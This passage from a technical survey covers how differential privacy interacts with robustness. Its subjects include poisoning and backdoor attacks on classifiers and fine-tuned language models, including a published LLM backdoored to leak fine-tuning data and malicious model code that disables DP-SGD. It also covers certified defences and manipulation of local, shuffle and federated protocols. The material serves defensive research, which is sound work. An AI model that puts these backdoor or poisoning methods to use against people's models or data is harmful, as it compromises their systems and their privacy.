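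With 10,000 coordinates, α = 0.01, ε = 1 and R = 100, the general theorem requires about 1.1 million records. An analysis that uses the shape of the ball requires about 200,000, again ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. Two estimators can be equally robust by the standard definition but differ greatly in how well they work with privacy.

Limits on what fast algorithms can do also carry over from robustness to privacy. Georgiev and Hopkins study the estimation of a mean with d coordinates, of which only k are nonzero. If d is a million and k is 100, a slow private algorithm needs on the order of k ln d records, or about 1,400. They argue that a fast private algorithm with a very low failure probability needs about k², or 10,000. Such an algorithm would automatically be robust, and a conjecture about finding hidden patterns in random graphs implies that no fast robust algorithm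 can succeed with fewer. The argument doesn't apply to fast algorithms that fail more often, and one of these needs only about k^1.5 records for means of limited size.

One example from Georgiev and Hopkins is learning a parity, a rule that labels a string of bits by whether an odd number of the bits in certain hidden positions are 1. This is easy when all the labels are correct, because each labeled string gives a linear equation and a computer can solve the equations together, but it is NP-hard when some labels are false. Fast private algorithms for learning parities exist, but Georgiev and Hopkins prove that if one were as reliable as the slow ones with the same amount of data, it would also work with some false labels. That is possible only if RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

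### Limiting the change instead of the error

Standard robustness guarantees limit how far an estimate is from the truth, but privacy depends on how much the estimate changes when records change. For the median of n normally distributed numbers, the usual robustness guarantee implies only that one false record moves the median by at most about 1/√n. Iverson and colleagues show that the median actually moves by about 1/n, so with 10,000 records the bound is about 100 times too large.

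They therefore propose measuring an estimator's empirical sensitivity, which is the most it can change when an adversary corrupts a fraction η of a typical sample. For any estimator of a d-dimensional Gaussian mean whose accuracy is close to the best possible, they prove that this change is at least about

η + √(ηd/n).

With 100 variables and 10,000 records, ten of them false, this is about 0.004, compared with a sampling error of 0.1. The second term does not require an adversary, because replacing ten honest records with ten other honest ones moves an accurate estimate by about that much.

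An estimator by Chen and colleagues matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. It tries to recover the mean of the honest sample instead of the population mean. One false record can ruin an ordinary sample mean, but an estimator can use the known shape of the Gaussian distribution to limit the damage. The mean it recovers then contains no sampling error beyond what the honest data already had.

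Chen and colleagues obtained the private estimates described earlier by applying the inverse-sensitivity mechanism to estimators of this kind. In high dimensions and with enough records, their total error is only slightly larger than that of the sample mean. The general theorem of Asi and colleagues allows an error four times as large as the robust estimator's, which is the increase expected from discarding fifteen sixteenths of the data.

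## Poisoned training data and altered inputs in neural networks

Private and robust methods are provably almost equally accurate at estimating a single number, but no such theorem covers neural networks. In poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to change the model. After training, an attacker can instead slightly alter an input so that the model misclassifies it. This altered input is called an adversarial example. For instance, changes too small to notice in a photo of a stop sign may lead a model to label it as a speed limit sign.

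Differentially private (DP) training limits the effect of a poisoned record because it limits the effect of every record. It gives no guarantee about altered inputs, because the definition of DP compares training sets, not inputs to a trained model. The same mathematics can protect a prediction against altered inputs if noise is added to the input instead of during training.

### What group privacy guarantees against poisoning

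Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, measured an attacker's success by a cost that is never negative and is low when the model behaves as the attacker wants. It could be the squared distance between the model's parameters and the ones the attacker prefers. The attacker knows all the training data and the algorithm, but not the random noise, and changes k records to make the expected cost J as low as possible. Under pure DP,

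J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean).

The proof applies the definition of DP to the event that the cost exceeds some value a. Changing one record can reduce the probability of this event by a factor of at most e^ε. The expected cost is the integral of these probabilities over all values of a, so it also falls by a factor of at most e^ε. Group privacy extends this to k records.

At ε = 0.1, an attacker with ten poisoned records cannot reduce the expected cost below 37% of its original value, and reducing it to 1% takes at least 47 records. At ε = 8, a single record could in principle reduce the cost to 0.03%, so the bound gives no useful protection.

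A positive δ weakens the bound further. If the cost lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5 on clean data, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the bound reaches zero at 86 poisoned records, whereas under pure DP it never does. The bound also assumes that a trusted party adds the noise. Attackers who add their own noise can do much more damage.

### Clipping and noise against real attacks

Ma and colleagues designed attacks that did less damage than the bound allows, and left the explanation to future work. They did not test DP-SGD, which clips gradients as well as adding noise. Clipping hinders many attacks whatever the value of ε. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones. In one experiment, the attacker added a single record to make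 a simple model misclassify a particular customer. Clipping without noise, which does not provide differential privacy, cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%.

Attackers can compensate for clipping by adding more records. When Hong and colleagues allowed this, at least 94% of attacks succeeded however tightly the gradients were clipped, although the average number of records needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Enough noise stopped most of these attacks too, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. Attackers can also design their records to work despite clipping. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) describes a backdoor that relies on the direction of the poisoned gradients, which clipping does not change, rather than their length.

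The bound also compares two privately trained models, one with poisoned data and one without, so it leaves open how good the clean private model is. This matters because a misread scan can harm a patient whether privacy noise or an attacker caused the error. In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) compared private models with an ordinary one instead. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten threes from fives and replaced five training records with mislabelled copies of a test image. Poisoning raised the ordinary model's loss on that image. Poisoning and privacy noise together raised it about 17 times as much in the median case at ε = 1, and about 27 times as much at ε = 0.5. The images most affected by poisoning were usually also the most affected by noise.

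Oprea and Jagielski added noise to the training objective, so their private models did not benefit from clipping. When they tested clipping without noise, it reduced the damage for about half of the targets. They concluded that DP is not itself a defence, and that DP-SGD's success against poisoning probably comes from clipping.

Later experiments have focused on backdoor attacks, in which the poisoned records contain a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or an odd word in a text, and a label chosen by the attacker. The trained model works normally except on inputs that contain the trigger. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) tested such an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, by poisoning 10% of one class, about 500 images. DP-SGD at ε = 2 held the attack's success rate to 1% or less, although group privacy gives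 no useful bound for 500 records at this ε. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 91.2% to 88.7%.

PATE without noise gave the best results when the attacker poisoned half of the class. Razmi and colleagues discarded the images on which too few teachers agreed, including many with triggers. This version of PATE has no DP guarantee, so its robustness came from splitting the data and requiring a large majority of teachers to agree.

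In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) repeated the test on a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they fine-tuned on 67,349 short texts to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the nonsense word "cf". The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label.

| Poisoned texts | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
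| 67 | 99% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy on clean texts was about 96% without a defence, 94% at ε = 8 and 88–90% at ε = 1.

Protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows, which Waheed and colleagues say follows the group privacy bound, but the bound is far too weak to explain the results. For 67 records at ε = 1, it allows an attacker to reduce the cost function by a factor of about 10²⁹, yet the attack almost always failed. The results were also nearly as good at ε = 8 as at ε = 1. This suggests that clipping and the general effect of noise matter more here than the formal guarantee.

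ONION, a defence designed for backdoors, did better against large attacks. It deletes words that look out of place, which kept the attack success rate at about 8% however many texts were poisoned and lowered accuracy by two points. However, a nonsense word is easy to detect, and a trigger made of ordinary words would probably be harder to find.

### Noise on the pixels

To protect a prediction against altered inputs, PixelDP treats a single image as the dataset and its pixels as the records. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues published the method in 2019. In its simplest form, the software adds Gaussian noise independently to each of many copies of the image, has the network label every copy and outputs the most common label.

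Two images now count as neighbours if the straight-line distance between their pixel values is at most L. Suppose the winning label gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂. By the definition of DP, an alteration of length L or less leaves the winner with a share of at least e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ) and the runner-up with at most e^ε p₂ + δ. The prediction therefore stays the same if

p₁ > e^(2ε) p₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ.

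With noise of standard deviation σ, the classical Gaussian formula gives L = σε/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) for ε below 1.

Later that year, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a much better bound for the same procedure, under the name randomised smoothing. They did not go through ε and δ. They asked directly how much an alteration can change the votes when the noise is Gaussian, which is the guessing game behind Gaussian DP. The prediction stays the same for every alteration shorter than

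R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of its area to the left.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the vote is 90% to 10%. Randomised smoothing certifies alterations of length up to 0.64, which is the most any method can certify from the vote shares alone with this noise. PixelDP certifies up to about 0.20. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so an alteration of length 0.64 could change every value by about 3 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

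In practice, the developer has to estimate the shares. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can only say with 95% confidence that p₁ is at least 99.7%, so R can be at most about 2.7σ. A higher σ raises R but makes the copies harder to classify.

Neither method makes the training data private. Both treat the pixels of the image being classified as the records to protect, but the network may have memorised the photos it was trained on. A hospital that used randomised smoothing when classifying scans would still need something like DP-SGD to protect the patients in its training set.

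### A joint certificate for backdoors

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input, so a certificate has to cover both changes together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats private training and noise on the input as parts of one DP computation. The developer trains many models on the same data with DP-SGD, gives them noisy copies of the input and takes the most common label.

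A single pair of ε and δ would waste much of the available protection, so the method uses the privacy profile δ(ε), which is the smallest valid δ for each ε. The label cannot change if

max e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1,

where each maximum is over all values of ε, including negative ones. The first term is the lowest share of votes that the winner can have after the attack. The second is the lowest share that can go to labels other than the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner is still ahead.

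For CIFAR-10, the researchers fine-tuned an image classifier with a noise multiplier of 3 and average batches of 128 from 50,000 images. They observe that each step of DP-SGD then behaves almost like ordinary Gaussian noise with no sampling. This gives a rough idea of the strength of the certificate after eight epochs, if the vote shares are known exactly:

- A 99% vote is safe against an attacker who adds or removes roughly 45 training images, and a 90% vote against roughly 25.
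- Group privacy from one pair, ε ≈ 0.16 at δ = 10⁻⁵, would protect the 99% vote against only about 25.
- If the attacker changes 20 training images, the 99% vote also withstands an alteration to the input of about 2.1 times the standard deviation of the input noise. Without poisoning, the figure is 2.3.

Forty-five images are 0.09% of the training data. Waheed and colleagues needed to poison 0.1% for a reliable backdoor, so certificates of this kind are close to covering attacks of realistic size, at least for small image classifiers.

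The method also works with deep partition aggregation, a vote like PATE's but without noise. R changed records affect at most R of the N models that vote. If the noise on the input has the profile δ_b(ε), the combined profile is

R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ_b(ε).

With 100 parts and a 90% vote, ten poisoned records reduce the largest input alteration the prediction can withstand from 1.28 to 1.08 standard deviations of the input noise.

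Such proofs are easy to get wrong. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* corrects a 2023 certificate by Shijie Liu and colleagues, which assumed that r poisoned examples could shift the sum of the gradients no further than one example can, when in fact they can shift it r times as far. The new method's main practical drawback is the computation it requires, because estimating the vote shares under DP-SGD means training many models. So far, the researchers have tested it only on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

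### Whether private training makes models easier to fool

Several studies since 2020 have found that models trained with DP-SGD are more vulnerable to altered inputs than ordinary models. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) attributes this to clipping and noise, which slow down training and leave the boundaries between classes less smooth.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* gives a theoretical explanation for small networks. The noise in DP-SGD adds random weights unrelated to the classes. Their effects largely cancel on an ordinary image, but an attacker can choose the direction of each pixel's change so that the effects all add up. With 3,072 random weights, such changes have about 44 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size. In the analysis, the extra error after T training steps is proportional to √T × d × σ, where d is the number of input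 values and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each step. Under a fixed privacy budget, more steps also require more noise per step, so longer training increases both T and σ.

A 2023 analysis by Zhang and Bu, cited in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), shows that DP models can nonetheless be robust to altered inputs. This is compatible with the two-layer analysis, which shows only that DP noise tends to make models less robust under certain conditions. The two-layer analysis assumes inputs of moderate dimension, and it mentions other work from 2026 in which DP noise helps networks generalise when the dimension is high. On current evidence, a developer who needs both privacy and robustness has to test the particular model, or add noise to its inputs and certify its predictions separately.

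### Adversarial training and membership leakage

The usual defence against altered inputs is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on altered copies of the training examples with the correct labels. This can make the training data less private. The model is trained to classify Alice's photo and every slightly different version of it correctly, so her photo influences the model more than it otherwise would. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Song and colleagues tested six such defences in 2019, and all six made membership inference more successful.

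Other researchers found that adversarial training made it easier to reconstruct typical training images from a model. A robust model has to rely on features that are meaningful to people, such as the shape of a face, and these are more useful to an attacker than the faint, fragile patterns that ordinary models often use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* argues that a model's reliance on these patterns is what protects its training data.

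The effect does not extend to every kind of leak. Waheed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps an attacker infer a person's race or sex from a model's output. On census records, where random guessing would be 50% accurate, the attacker's accuracy rose only from 59% to 61% for race and from 65% to 67% for sex, which they consider insignificant. The results on photos of faces were inconsistent, and the training had not made those models very robust.

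DP-SGD can limit the leakage from adversarial training if all the altered copies of one example count as a single record. The developer then averages the copies' gradients before clipping, so that together they have no more influence than one ordinary example. Creating the copies requires extra computation.

### Poisoning that makes other people's data leak

Poisoning can also be used to attack privacy. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Alice's photo is in a training set, and adds several copies of it with the wrong label. The model learns the wrong label if the original photo is absent. If the original is present, its correct label pulls the model back towards the right answer, so the photo makes a larger difference than it would in clean data. Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in *Truth Serum* (2022).

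DP limits these attacks as strictly as any others. The definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs where both datasets contain all the attacker's records and only Alice's record differs. Because the attacker's records are the same in both, group privacy does not apply and ε does not grow with their number. Poisoning may still bring the leakage closer to the limit that ε sets. This matters most for models with a high ε, which people often defend on the grounds that ordinary attacks on them fail. At ε = 8, the limit allows an attack to identify 99.97% of members while wrongly flagging only 0.03% of outsiders.

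An attacker can also tamper with a model before it is trained on private data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the attacker publishes a language model with a hidden backdoor. After a company fine-tunes the model on private data, the attacker uses the backdoor to make it repeat those data. DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting model, including a malicious one. In tests on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, scores for how closely the extracted text matched the private data were between 51 and 90 without DP, and 3.5 or less at every ε from 4 to 16. However, DP also reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by at least two thirds, and fine-tuning took about 1.5 times as much time and memory.

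DP-SGD offers no protection if the attacker also controls the training software. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) considers downloaded models that come with their own code, which many developers run without checking. An attacker can use this code to make the model memorise secrets, such as passwords, from the fine-tuning data. DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced the attack's success rate to zero, though it also removed more than half of what the model gained from fine-tuning. However, the malicious code can detect that DP-SGD is running and switch it off.

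## Dishonest contributors when individual data are hidden

If a trusted party collects the data and adds the noise, a false record can influence the result no more than a true one. If people instead add their own noise, or the system hides their individual contributions, attackers among them can have more influence and be harder to detect.

### How local noise magnifies a false report

In the tax survey with randomised response at ε = 1, the analyst subtracts 0.27 per respondent from the number of "yes" answers and divides the result by 0.46. Each "yes" therefore adds (1 − 0.27)/0.46 = 1.58 to the estimated number of evaders, and each "no" subtracts 0.58. For an honest evader, the two average out to exactly 1. An attacker can skip the randomisation, always say "yes" and count as 1.58 people. The general formula is

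e^ε/(e^ε − 1),

which gives 10.5 people at ε = 0.1. The table shows the effect when 10% of honest respondents have evaded tax and 1% of all respondents are attackers who always say "yes".

| ε | People each attacker counts as | Estimated share of evaders | Standard error with a million respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 20.4% | 1.0 points |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.4% | 0.2 points |
| 1 | 1.6 | 11.5% | 0.1 points |
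| 4 | 1.02 | 10.9% | 0.01 points |

If the attackers lied about their taxes but then randomised their answers as instructed, the estimate would be 10.9% at every ε. A larger survey reduces the standard error, but not the error from a fixed share of attackers. The analyst can't filter out the attackers, because any honest respondent might also answer "yes".

Other local protocols have the same weakness. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, studied protocols in which no user's message depends on anyone else's. They proved that if k of the n users are attackers, the worst-case error in an estimated proportion is at least about

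(1/ε) × (1/√n + k/n)

for small ε. The 1/√n term is present even if everyone is honest. Attackers who only lied about their data could cause an error of k/n, so local DP magnifies their effect by about 1/ε.

The proof has two steps. First, any local DP method for a yes-or-no question is equivalent to randomised response followed by processing of the answer, so an attack on randomised response works against all of them. Second, the attack can look just like honest data. Suppose there are a million users, half of whom have some trait, ε is 0.1, and 10,000 of the users are attackers who always say "yes". The collector should expect 505,000 "yes" answers, the same number as from an honest population in which 60% have the trait. The collector has to give nearly the same estimate in both cases, so at least one estimate will be wrong by about five percentage points or more.

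Local DP is unavoidably vulnerable to dishonest contributors because each message has to be almost independent of the user's data. Even a large difference between two populations then makes only a small difference to the messages. The collector has to treat that small difference as meaningful, so a few attackers can mislead the collector by imitating it. For the same reason, applying a robust estimator to the messages does not solve the problem.

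Questions with many possible answers are more vulnerable. If the collector wants to know how often people type each of d words, k attackers can shift the estimated distribution by about k√d/(εn). With 10,000 words and ε = 1, attackers who make up about 1% of users can make the estimate worthless, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Cheu and colleagues found that protocols that are equally accurate with honest users can differ greatly in how far attackers can manipulate them. In the simplest protocol, each user sends a noisy bit for every word, which allows an error √d times larger than the figure above. In the best protocols, each user sends a single bit in total.

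### Promoting a chosen item

Some attackers want to make particular items look popular, such as a phishing page in a browser company's statistics on homepages. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) studied attackers who do this with fake accounts, which cost between 0.4 and 50 cents each.

In one standard protocol, each report contains a bit for every item. The bit for the user's own item is 1 half the time, and every other bit is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). A fake user sets the bits for all the target items to 1, then sets enough other bits at random to make the total look normal. Let β be the share of fake users, r the number of targets and f the targets' total true frequency. The attack raises the targets' total estimated frequency by

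β(2r − f) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1).

If 5% of users are fake, ε = 1 and the attack targets a single item that 1% of honest users have, the item's estimated frequency rises by 15.8 percentage points. With a million honest users, this is 82 times the estimate's standard deviation. The attack becomes more effective as ε falls, which is also when privacy is stronger. A protocol in which each user reports a single item, sometimes replaced by a random one, is much more vulnerable when there are many possible items. With 1,024 items, 300 fake accounts per million users would add about 18 percentage points.

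Cao and colleagues also tested defences in which the collector adjusts the estimates so that none is negative and they add up to 100%, or removes groups of users whose reports share an unusual combination of 1s. With ten targets, the attack on the standard protocol raised their total estimated frequency by 158 percentage points. Adjusting the estimates reduced this to 46 points, and removing suspicious users reduced it almost to zero. But in another protocol, where users report a scrambled version of their item, the attack still gained 43 points with both defences in place. Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2025), in *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy*, found that adjusting the estimates had limited effect, especially at small ε, as did a newer defence that tries to subtract the fake users' influence.

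Another approach is to design the protocol so that no report can do much damage. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy*, proposed such a protocol in July 2026 for users who each have several items:

1. The collector gives each user a random sign, plus or minus, for every item.
2. The user adds up the signs of her own items and clips the total to a range of about plus or minus the square root of the number of items she has.
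3. She randomises the clipped total and sends the result, which can be a single bit.
4. The collector multiplies each report by that user's signs, averages the results and corrects for the clipping.

A false report raises only the items whose signs match it. An attacker with ten targets will usually find that some of them have the wrong sign. If each user has s of the d items, Zhao and colleagues prove that the total error over all items is at most about

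d√s/(ε√n) + k√(ds)/(εn),

however the k attackers behave, as long as they cannot choose which users to corrupt. With 10,000 users, 100 items, ten items per user and ε = 1, the two terms are equal when 10% of users are attackers. At that point, the attack adds about as much error as the noise, ignoring constants.

The experiments used ε = 1, up to 10% attackers, and attacks designed for each protocol. The new protocol's error grew slowly with the number of attackers, while the error of one older protocol rose quickly. Collision, another earlier protocol, was also robust on three real datasets where users had only one or two items each, but the new protocol was much more robust on film ratings, where users had up to 100 items each.

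These tests measured the total error over all items, so they are less informative about attackers who want to promote just one item. When users have one item each, the paper's formulas imply that an attacker with a single target still counts as about 2.2 people at ε = 1.

### Mixing anonymous reports

In the shuffle model, an intermediary called a shuffler removes the names from users' reports and passes the reports on in random order. The collector can't tell whose report is whose, so each user needs to add much less noise. For counts, the error can be about as small as in the central model. With a million users and ε = 1, the error is roughly one person, compared with 1,000 under local DP.

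Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* that anonymity also protects attackers. In some of the most accurate protocols, honest users sometimes send extra random bits as noise. An attacker can send up to n such bits, and in the worst case the collector will not notice. Under local DP, the collector could reject extra reports from the same account. In some shuffle protocols, the number of messages per user is fixed, so the collector can detect that there are extra messages but usually can't tell which ones to discard.

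Wang and colleagues propose dividing the users into halves, quarters and so on, down to individuals. Every group runs the protocol separately, and the collector compares each group's result with the sum of its two halves' results. If the difference is too large to be noise, the collector uses the halves' results instead. The method works for counts, sums and other statistics where a group's result is the sum of its subgroups' results.

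Without attackers, the error is at most a constant factor larger than in the original protocol. With k attackers, the error in a count can grow to about k × log³ n. For a million users and one attacker, that is about 2,600, more than the roughly 1,000 from noise in a local protocol. The formula ignores constants, which could change this comparison.

Attackers can also weaken other people's privacy, because each user in the shuffle model relies partly on noise from the others. If half of the users leave out their noise, the rest have to add twice as much to make up for it. Attackers can also tell the collector which reports are theirs, which leaves fewer reports for the other users' reports to be mixed with. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2026) gives an example with 600,000 users, 10% of whom collude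 with the collector. For a common type of protocol, this can raise ε from 1 to 7.2.

Much of that jump probably comes from the proof. The usual formula for the benefit of shuffling applies only if each user's local ε is below a limit, which is lower when there are fewer users. For 600,000 users and the paper's δ of 10⁻¹², the limit is about 7.2. With fewer honest users, the formula no longer applies, and only the local guarantee remains.

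Both problems disappear if the shuffler adds the noise. In the 2025 design by Murakami and colleagues, users encrypt their true answers and send them to the shuffler, which can't read them. The shuffler discards some at random, adds dummy answers for each item and mixes everything. Attackers have no noise to skip, so they gain no extra influence at low ε, and users who collude with the collector don't raise anyone's ε. In experiments, the best version's squared error was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than that of earlier shuffle protocols. But users have to trust the shuffler to follow the rules and not collude with the collector, so the 2026 paper runs the shuffler on attested hardware.

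### Hidden updates in federated learning

In federated learning, a server can protect itself from malicious devices with robust aggregation, such as taking the median of each parameter's updates instead of the mean, or discarding the most extreme values. Secure aggregation prevents the server from using these methods because it hides the individual updates. In a simple version, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks random to the server, but the secret numbers cancel out in the total.

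A malicious device can mask a poisoned update correctly, and the server will add it to the total like any other, as Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) point out in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*. When updates are masked, clipping, which often reduces the damage from poisoned examples in DP-SGD, has to happen on the device. A malicious device can skip it unless the protocol requires proof that its update is short enough. The paper describes an attack on a keyboard model in which fewer than 0.01% of phones made the model suggest the attacker's words 94% of the time. Less visibility also helps participants who only want to improve the scores that determine their rewards, a problem that *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) discusses.

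In principle, a server can run robust aggregation on encrypted updates. With nine clients and a model of 713,000 parameters, one such system took over two minutes per aggregation, 110 times as long as an encrypted system without robust aggregation.

Clients who do not trust a server that can see their individual updates have to add DP noise themselves. In a model with a million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 1 per parameter has length about 1,000, so two honest updates of length at most 1 typically end up about 1,400 apart once the noise is added. An attacker can send an update of length 1,000 in a harmful direction, and it will be no longer than the noisy honest updates and no further from them than they are from each other.

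### When privacy and robustness are compatible

Early results suggested that DP and robust aggregation might be incompatible for large models. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) that simply combining the two gives guarantees that get worse as the number of parameters grows. Their follow-up, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), showed that many existing proofs of robust training no longer hold once honest clients add noise. Both papers used a definition of robustness that later work found too restrictive, and the second now begins with a note referring readers to an improved analysis.

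Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, calculated the cost more precisely. They considered n clients with m examples each, of which k are malicious, and a server that follows the protocol but may try to learn about the clients' data. For a model with d parameters, the lowest possible error is about

d/(ε²nm²) + k/(ε²nm²) + kG²/n,

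ignoring logarithmic factors, where G measures how much the honest clients' data differ. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the third is the cost of robustness alone. The second is the extra cost of having both. It is k/d times the first, so with ten malicious clients and a million parameters, it is negligible.

The proof of the lower bound holds only for small ε, below about 0.007 for 100 clients with 1,000 examples each. One method achieves the bound for certain convex problems. It considers every group of n − k updates, measures each group's variance in the direction where it is largest, and averages the group for which this variance is smallest. This catches attackers who shift every parameter slightly in a coordinated way. A median computed separately for each parameter can miss these shifts, which add up over many parameters.

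The method's main obstacle is its running time, which grows exponentially with the number of attackers and cubically with the number of parameters. Allouah and colleagues tested it on a model with 69 parameters and seven clients. A later version avoids the exponential growth, but its running time still grows cubically with the number of parameters, which is impractical for a model with millions of them.

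Clients can also reduce the noise by trusting each other a little. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025), clients use shared random numbers to add noise that partly cancels out across clients, and the server then applies robust aggregation. Unlike in secure aggregation, the server can still compare individual noisy updates. The method was much more accurate than local DP and came close to central DP, even when malicious clients colluded with the server. The most difficult data tested were small images of clothing.

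In November 2026, *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* analysed a less hostile setting. Suppose each hospital holds n patient records and adds DP noise to a summary before sharing it. In a fraction η of the hospitals, all of the records may be false, but these hospitals still run the DP algorithm correctly. If n and ε are the same for every hospital, privacy and contamination each add error, but their combination adds no further error. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, contamination adds an error of about η/√n. With 5% of hospitals contaminated and 100 records per hospital, this error is about 0.005.

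The accuracy losses from privacy and robustness are separate here because the false data have to pass through the privacy algorithm like everyone else's. According to 2022 work cited by Allouah and colleagues, they are also separate under local DP if attackers only falsify their data before randomising it. Privacy and robustness conflict when attackers can bypass the algorithm and choose their messages freely.

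The effects of privacy noise and contamination can interact again if hospitals differ in size or ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the lowest possible error then depends on a single group of hospitals with similar sizes and privacy settings, and this group may hold only a tiny share of the data. The best group for limiting privacy noise might be many small clinics with a high ε, while the best for limiting contamination might be a few large hospitals with a low ε. If no group limits both well, the error can be larger than either problem would cause alone.

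## Differential privacy as protection against strategic lying

People may also submit false data because the result affects them. A buyer may understate what she would pay, and a resident may give a false address so that the city builds a hospital closer to her home. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules that choose an outcome, such as a price or a location, based on reports from people who may lie. A rule is truthful if nobody can gain by lying, whatever others report.

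With three or more possible outcomes and no restrictions on people's preferences, the only truthful rules that don't use chance are dictatorships, in which one person's report decides the outcome. Payments make a truthful rule possible if the goal is the greatest total benefit, but not for every goal. Differential privacy (DP) suits many more goals but gives a weaker guarantee, which is that a person can gain only a little by lying.

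### How DP limits the gain from lying

Let Alice's utility, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much she likes an outcome. Under pure DP, every outcome is at least e^(−ε) times as likely if she tells the truth as if she lies. Her expected utility is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so

expected utility from the truth ≥ e^(−ε) × expected utility from lying.

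If a rule is ε-differentially private and a person's utility lies between 0 and 1, lying raises her expected utility by at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is never more than ε. McSherry and Talwar observed this in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). The proof is nearly the same as the one that limits how far poisoned records can reduce an attacker's cost. The bound holds for any preferences, so the designer of the rule does not need to know them.

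DP also limits how much a lie can reduce the probability of outcomes Alice dislikes. Together, the two limits cap her gain at (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about ε/2 when ε is small. If the outcomes are worth between $0 and $100 to her and ε = 0.1, a lie gains her at most $5 on average.

When k people coordinate their lies, group privacy replaces ε with kε. At ε = 0.01, ten people can raise any member's expected utility by at most 0.05. Ordinary truthful rules often lack this protection. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by lying alone, but the runner-up can agree to bid nothing in return for a share of the winner's savings.

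As with poisoning, these limits hold only if a trusted party adds the noise.

### Choosing a price

Suppose a seller of software, which costs nothing to copy, has four potential buyers who value it at $1, $1, $1 and $3.01. At a price of $1, all four buy and the revenue is $4. At $3.01, one person buys and the revenue is $3.01. At $3.02, nobody buys.

If a seller asks for bids and charges the price that would bring in the most revenue, buyers have a reason to lie. Suppose three buyers value an item at $1 and a fourth values it at $3.01. If they all bid honestly, the seller charges $1 and earns $4. If one of the $1 buyers bids 76 cents instead, revenue would be $3.04 at 76 cents, $3 at $1 and $3.01 at $3.01, so the price falls to 76 cents and that buyer saves 24 cents. A University of Pennsylvania lecture points out that the best price always equals somebody's bid, and that person has a strong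 incentive to change it.

Adding noise to the best price does not work. Suppose three buyers bid $1 and a fourth bids $3.01, so the best price is $1. If the noise raises the price to $1.01, the three $1 buyers leave. The noise would also have to be very large. If one of the $1 buyers bids nothing, the best price jumps to $3.01, so at ε = 0.1 the Laplace noise needs a scale of at least $20.

The exponential mechanism avoids both problems by scoring each price by its revenue and choosing one at random, with higher-scoring prices more likely to be chosen. One bid can change the revenue at a given price by at most that price, even when it greatly changes the best price. The seller has to fix the list of prices before seeing the bids, because the list could otherwise reveal a bid. The table shows the probability of each price at ε = 0.1 as the number of buyers grows and their mix stays the same,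 for a list containing only $1, $3.01 and $3.02.

| Buyers | $1 | $3.01 | $3.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 400 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | nearly 100% | 1 in 13 million | almost never |

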